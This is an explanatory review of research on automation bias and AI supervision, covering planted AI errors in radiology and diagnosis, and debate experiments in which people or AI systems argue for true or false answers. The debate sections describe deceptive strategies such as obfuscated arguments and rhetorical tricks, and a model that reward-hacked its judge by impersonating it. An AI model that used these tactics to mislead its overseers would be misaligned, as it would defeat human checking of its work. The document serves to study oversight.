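Participants answered aloud and also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group that faced a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Many people apparently went along with the group in public while privately disagreeing, but felt little need to do this with a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Any influence the AI had probably didn't come from fear of disapproval.

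The study doesn't show whether people deferred to the AI or found its arguments persuasive. The difference matters because changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not excessive trust. The human majority gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether the same sentences would have been as persuasive coming from a person, or without the label "AI". Participants also didn't give an answer before hearing the AI's, so nobody can identify which individual answers it changed.

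Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, were more sceptical in their written comments. They often questioned the robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons. These comments may understate the robot's influence. A 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, which *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* cites, suggests that people tend to follow ChatGPT's moral advice while underestimating how much it affects them.

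## Radiologists and doctors given planted AI errors

Participants in the drone experiment could not look at the picture again before accepting the robot's answer. Radiologists can look at a scan again, and they have trained for years to read scans, so we might expect them to catch most of an AI system's mistakes. Several researchers have tested this by planting errors in the advice given to radiologists and other doctors.

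### Mammograms with false ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every mammogram, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance.

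The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The figures for their average experience reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Experience with mammograms | Right when the "AI" was right | Right when the "AI" was wrong |
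|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Applying these rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set gives estimated overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group and about 71% for the very experienced group. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%.

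The inexperienced group's accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not all of that gap is necessarily harm from the wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists did without AI. If the inexperienced group would have been right half the time on their own, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 30. The wrong advice also may not have caused all of their errors, since BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion and still choose a wrong one.

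Deferring to the system was fairly reasonable for the inexperienced group, who gave its accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. After watching it get ten out of ten, a radiologist with five months' practice had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The very experienced group's errors are more worrying, although that group had only five people.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. The results show that false alarms changed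 the inexperienced readers' judgements, but there were too few readers to establish that experts are unaffected.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A language model gives reasons for its advice, and doctors can usually choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

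The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and their usual reference sources. The researchers offered half of the doctors the model's recommendations unchanged, and offered the other half versions in which they had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three other doctors then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

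Doctors in the group with planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 percentage points.

The effect was probably larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases contained no planted errors and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. As in the mammogram study, nobody worked without AI, so we don't know whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

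Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people without AI. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give and briefly explain either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People with access to the model consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

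| | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Right without AI | 45.8% |
| Right when the available AI was accurate | 71.0% |
| Right when the available AI was faulty | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI after consulting it, when it was accurate | 92.7% |
| Followed the AI after consulting it, when it was faulty | 79.8% |

People with access to the AI were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

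Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% probably overstates how often this happened. The AI's faulty answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents before seeing the AI agree would count as surrendering. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they saw the AI's, so the results can't separate these people from those who gave up a correct answer.

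The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. It implies that people with access to a faulty AI gave roughly 30% fewer correct answers than they would have without it.

Even when the AI was wrong on half of the puzzles, people who could use it averaged about 51%, five points higher than people without it. They accepted most of its errors, but they gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

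### Why people accept the errors

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias:

- People search less for themselves because the machine seems to have done the searching.
- They see evidence against the advice but give it too little weight.
- They have too much other work, or too little time, to check.

Dratsch and colleagues recorded ratings, reading times and confidence. A chart accompanying RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less or getting used to the software, and the recorded measures cannot distinguish between the two. The researchers said they planned to use eye tracking next.

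AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras recorded where they looked. The tool made the errors itself, but the researchers chose the cases so that errors would be common. The tool had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases.

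For those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These omission errors (missing marks) misled readers about as much as the wrong ratings did in Dratsch and colleagues' study. That study could not examine omissions in the same way because its system rated every image.

The eye-tracking data provide some support for the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the tool missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with a 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity. Perhaps readers looked at many of the cancers but dismissed them because the tool had not marked them. Testing this would require knowing whether each reader who missed a cancer had looked directly at it, which this average doesn't show.

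Searching less is not always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also tracked radiologists' eyes, as they read 150 mammograms with and without a real AI tool. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the 12 radiologists looked at tumours and other lesions for longer with the tool (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and spent less time on the rest of the breast. Their total reading time was about the same, and their average performance on a combined measure of accuracy improved. A radiologist who lets an accurate tool direct their attention may be searching more efficiently, but the same habit becomes dangerous when the tool misses something.

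False alarms had a different effect in the Nottingham experiment. When the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. The tool displayed a suspicion score with each mark. In one published example, the scores were only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried.

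Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, giving 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people no limit. Without AI, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted a faulty AI followed it about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Across all three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure were more likely to replace it with another wrong answer.

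This is evidence against the idea that hurry alone makes people accept more bad advice, at least on short puzzles. It doesn't settle whether workload does, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had other tasks competing for their attention, and nobody in these experiments had a second task. A radiologist with a long list of patients and a ringing phone may behave differently.

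Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to follow advice whatever its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A study that only includes advice from an AI can't rule out this explanation.

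Researchers also sometimes call any overreliance "automation bias". *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee examined the image carefully.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 participants and a simulated AI. Some participants made their own decision first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs helped people who enjoy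 effortful thinking more than others.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer, which may have reduced their overreliance. If so, people who see the AI's answer straight away in ordinary work probably overrely more than those participants did.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted a faulty AI, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

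They still followed most of the faulty advice. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because everyone in the group received both. Immediate feedback would be hard to provide in medicine, where a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for a year or more. A hospital could instead mix old cases with known outcomes into radiologists' work, though reading them would take time.

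Explanations have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind each rating. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the ratings by one category. The article reports that the heatmaps reduced the least experienced readers' rate of automation bias from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases.

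I would not expect a heatmap to work this well against a real error.

If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original reading, they may have shown readers that an altered rating didn't match. When a model makes a real error, its heatmap will probably highlight the area that caused the error. The heatmaps also came last, after the readers had seen the same images twice. Dratsch and colleagues' supposed AI displayed heatmaps too, and radiologists still accepted many of its errors.

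Training and warnings are cheaper, but there is less evidence that they work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may tend to overrely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and were still misled. But, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

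Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested neither. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) summarises an editorial on the study in which Pascal Baltzer proposed using AI in the background to sort cases. A large Swedish trial has since tested a form of this.

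### Why screening with real AI found more cancers

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a trial with about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

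| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Sánchez, who brings together the trial's three main reports, adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. So the AI reduced their work while helping them find more cancers.

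These results are consistent with the planted-error experiments. Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong AI advice, while the Swedish trial measured the average over all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiment than in clinical use.

Both results can be true. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 85 of the cancers and misses 15.

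| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 85 | 63 | 75 |
| AI misses the cancer | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

When the AI misses a cancer, radiologists find it 40% of the time instead of 73%, a drop about as large as in the Nottingham experiment. As a result, five women whose cancer would otherwise have been found go undiagnosed. But the AI's marks help radiologists find 12 cancers they would have missed, so they find seven more overall. The totals are close to those in the Swedish trial, but the split between cancers the AI marks and cancers it misses is made up.

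More generally, if the AI misses a share *m* of cancers,

change in cancers found = (1 − m) × gain when the AI marks a cancer − m × loss when it misses one

In the example, where the gain is 14 percentage points and the loss is 33, the AI helps overall if it misses fewer than about 30% of cancers. A strong bias makes each AI error more harmful, but an AI that is accurate enough can still be worth using.

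The Swedish clinics used the AI to choose which mammograms a second radiologist would read. This may also have contributed to the benefit, even if radiologists' responses to the AI's marks were biased. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from each part.

The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

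The Swedish trial is much better evidence than the planted-error experiments for deciding whether to use AI in screening. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on measures such as trust and reliance often miss when AI is useful to clinicians. The trial's results support them, since a hospital that looked only at Dratsch and colleagues' figures might have rejected a system that helps.

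The planted-error experiments are more relevant than the Swedish trial to someone who counts on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes. The trial did not report how often radiologists found cancers that the AI had missed, and the total number found could rise even if they rarely did. It also did not test whether they remained as good at reading scans without AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so something else may have caused the drop, but a loss of skill would make doctors worse at catching the AI's errors.

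An accurate AI system does not always help doctors, either. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the result may differ from mammography because the output is harder to check. A radiologist can look again at the area the AI has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one.

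## Human experts playing honest and lying AI advisers

In the planted-error experiments, nobody defended the advice the doctors read. A more capable AI system might argue for a wrong answer, choose which evidence its supervisor sees and reply to every objection. To study this, researchers have openly asked people to play the AI and told some of them to lie.

### Replacing AI debaters with people

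The idea grew out of debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. But a judge with strong biases might reward whichever debater best exploits those biases, and then debate would make supervision worse.

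In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wanted researchers to find out how well people judge debates. AI systems could not yet debate realistically in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both AI debaters. They called this a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz technique in which the replacements are not secret.

A useful task has to meet several conditions, of which these are the main ones:

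- The experimenters know the right answer, so they can tell whether the judge reached it.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise the judge might as well answer alone.
- Nothing in the debaters' manner gives the liar away. People who are lying may sound nervous or take longer to reply, and an AI system might do neither.

The wrong answer also has to be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. For example, a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not help the judge, who could not check either side's claim.

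Irving and Askell had already built a simple game of this kind. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who could not see it. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by drawing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller parts of the picture, until one pixel could settle the disagreement. But the judge could also expose the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI system might find it easy, so researchers could learn little about debate between AI systems from such a win.

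Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

Honest debaters might win even a long run of debates only because their opponents lied badly. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters who had practised and were trying to win, though they accepted that a better dishonest strategy might still exist.

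### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described two such strategies that they had found in human debates for OpenAI. Most of the debates were about simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

One strategy was to use ambiguous language, which lets a debater change what a claim means after an opponent attacks it. Barnes and Christiano proposed a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy cannot adjust its answer because it does not know what has happened since. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda that experiments with people cannot fully reproduce this, since nobody can save a copy of a person's mind.

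The other strategy was what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. The liar gives a long argument, and both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can say with confidence which step is wrong.

Suppose an argument has 50 steps and each one looks 98% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The argument is probably unsound, but any single step the honest debater attacks will probably turn out to be fine. A judge who expects the honest debater to point to a mistake may then side with the liar.

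### Debates about stories the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues' test of Irving and Askell's proposal is the largest described here. Its 19 participants, who took turns as judges and experts, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

The questions were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. They were hard: most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The experts read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the experts chose to quote. A debate went as follows:

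1. The judge stated how likely each answer was.
2. The two experts wrote opening statements at the same time, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software marked genuine quotations so that nobody could fake them.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities, and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue.
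4. The experts replied in turn. The judge saw neither reply until both were ready, because liars often took longer to write.

In consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The expert could write twice as much per round as a debater could, so the judge received about as much text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people rate a model's answers and the model may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

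They scored each judge with this formula:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer. The score is log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or −0.25. If the judge is instead 90% sure of the wrong answer, *p* is 0.1 and the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or −3.42. The best possible score is 0, and a judge who says "50–50" and stops at once gets −1. The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

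Michael and colleagues also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judges who were right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human experts | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

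With human experts, judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and they needed fewer rounds. Debate between people was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering "50–50" at the start. In the other conditions, judges were usually right, but they lost more points through extra rounds and confident mistakes than they gained.

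Debate's ten-point advantage is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent although the same people took part repeatedly. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. This rate is high given that judges knew the consultant was as likely to be lying as not. People who use real AI systems seldom get such a clear warning, so they may be easier to fool.

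### What went wrong when judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a lying consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest expert did not make good use of important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Judges also stopped too soon. 25% of the failed debates ended after a single round, and another 8% ended as soon as the judge switched sides, so nobody could answer the judge's new reasoning. Requiring one more round after a switch would be an easy remedy.

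These percentages describe only about two dozen failures of each kind, so the ranking of causes is rough. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for long technical arguments, which may have no equivalent of the short quotation that can often settle a question about a story.

### From skilled people to stronger AI

Michael and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a weak expert and the human debaters as strong ones. Accuracy was higher with the strong experts in debate (84%, against 78% with GPT-4) but lower in consultancy (74%, against 80%). They are hopeful about debate because it will become more useful, and relying on a single adviser more dangerous, if this pattern continues as AI systems get better at arguing.

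The table is weak evidence for such a pattern, because neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones. GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than skill. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it lied poorly. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model is less persuasive when instructed to defend something it does not believe. An experiment that instructs a model to lie may therefore underestimate how persuasive a model would be if it lied without being told to or believed its wrong answer.

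The list of errors only partly supports the conclusion. More skilled honest debaters would miss less evidence, but more skilled liars would invent better stories, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which improvement would matter more. Human debaters also cannot show what a system would try if it were far better at arguing than any person.

The experts knew more than the judge because they had read the story, and the judge could have caught most lies by reading it too. But a person who supervises an advanced AI system may have all of its code and still not understand it.

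### When AI systems do the debating

AI systems can now debate well enough for researchers to test some of this directly. There is some support for one half of the prediction, that better consultants are more dangerous. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, whether or not the consultants were right, and so became less accurate.

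The evidence on debate is more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Debate between AI systems helped the judge when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and it helped more when researchers selected for persuasive arguments. Debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

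Carro and colleagues then tested human judges without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated facts about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned a single consultant.

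The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it left judges only slightly more accurate than chance. The debate group had also started lower than the consultancy group. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to establish that the final 57.6% is better than 48.8%. More confident judges were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled these debate judges with others who later discussed the debate in a group, 61% were right after reading it, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

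*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also examines prior beliefs. It compared human judges with AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After AI debates, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time and the AI judges 78.5%. Debate helped AI judges less reliably in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but did not significantly help most of the other AI judges.

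Rhetorical style can move human judges towards the truth or away from it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to influence how judges read everything after it. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have a smaller effect, though a system trained against human judges for months might have a considerably larger one.

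### Training and checking with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by having a weaker AI judge reward the solutions it rated correct. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

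Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed reliable for much longer during training. This is good evidence for the central idea of debate, that an opponent makes cheating harder.

However, in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Michael and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this weakness, since their debaters had a strict length limit from the start.

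A critic does not always help, even when nobody is training it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five stronger AI systems with weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection without checking it. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique.

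Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this one is plausible and easy to test. Before relying on an AI critic, a developer could measure whether it finds errors the supervisor misses and whether the supervisor investigates its criticisms.

### Doing better than simply believing the model

Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The adviser was wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. Real AI systems are right much more often, so a supervisor who always believes one may do quite well. A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it rates as more likely to be correct, and a method of supervision should beat that baseline to be worth using.

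Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people with a chat assistant scored 75% on exam questions and the model alone scored 66%. People averaged 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This casts some doubt on the idea that careful questioning produced the gain, although harder questions may have prompted longer conversations. The pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answered when they knew and otherwise copied the model.

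A person who knew just over a quarter of the answers, and copied the model on the rest with its usual 66% accuracy, would score 75% without catching a single error. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same person would score about 96%, barely better than the model alone. Prior knowledge does not explain the results from the other half of the 2022 experiment, which asked about a story that participants could not have known beforehand and had no time to finish.

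Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these unaided, and the model was right on 75% of them. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, and their final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its original answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

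The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Again, neither group beat the 75% it would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answers.

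Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who found the law confusing wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as confirmation. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

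Good checking should on average lower people's confidence in wrong answers, even if it does not expose all of them, but here it raised their confidence. A rise in confidence is not always a mistake, because finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it. The finding also rests on only 12 questions that the model got wrong, all in fields where a beginner might easily misread a source, so specialists might have done better.

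For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions on its list would lead a beginner towards the right answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106, while two others scored close to chance.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment with a leading model in which human judges did better using a method such as debate than using open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which side to argue. Elasky and colleagues have since shown this improvement for some AI judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges but assigned the consultant's side, so they did not test open consultancy.

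### Two games of deception chess

Judges in these experiments answered one question at a time. In 2023 a few volunteers ran an experiment closer to a long project, in which a person has to act on advice repeatedly. A chess player played against a computer while three stronger players gave advice. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose, and the player did not know which was which.

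*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, puts the player, Alex, at a rating of very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers at up to about 1,600. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, had wanted a wider gap. Alex and the three advisers discussed each move in a group chat. The game lasted about two and a half hours, and Alex won.

Alex won without working out whom to trust. Afterwards he thought it 70% likely that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice so that Alex would trust a bad suggestion later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. At one point Aphyer tried to put Alex off a move that the honest adviser supported, by making up a danger that his queen might get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved Alex from a serious mistake.

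Alex said he had judged the moves instead of the advisers. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and he avoided anything that looked risky. This caution also led him to turn down a strong sacrifice that the honest adviser recommended. In the terms used earlier, his reliance was mostly sound although his trust was misplaced.

Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game. His advisers had online ratings of about 1,900. He mixed up the notation several times and made at least one move that nobody had intended. With time running out, a liar urged him to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. Max took the rook, lost his queen and soon the game. Yet he was better than Alex at identifying the liars. Afterwards he was sure that one adviser had lied, and when he learned there had been two liars, he named the other with 90%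 confidence.

These two games cannot show that people cope with lying advisers until the gap in skill becomes too wide. The player, the advisers and the opponent all changed between the games, and neither player played a game without advisers for comparison. One win in two games is statistically compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The organiser had hoped to run many more games but ran only these two.

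The second game also led to a disagreement about the experiment's purpose. The organiser thought the short time and the confusion over notation were flaws that made the result harder to interpret. One reader replied that they were part of the test, because people who rely on AI advisers to solve a problem they barely understand will also be confused and short of time. A good adviser should notice this and help. The honest adviser could have stopped the game to explain the notation, and if he feared that Max would not trust him, that would also be a useful finding.

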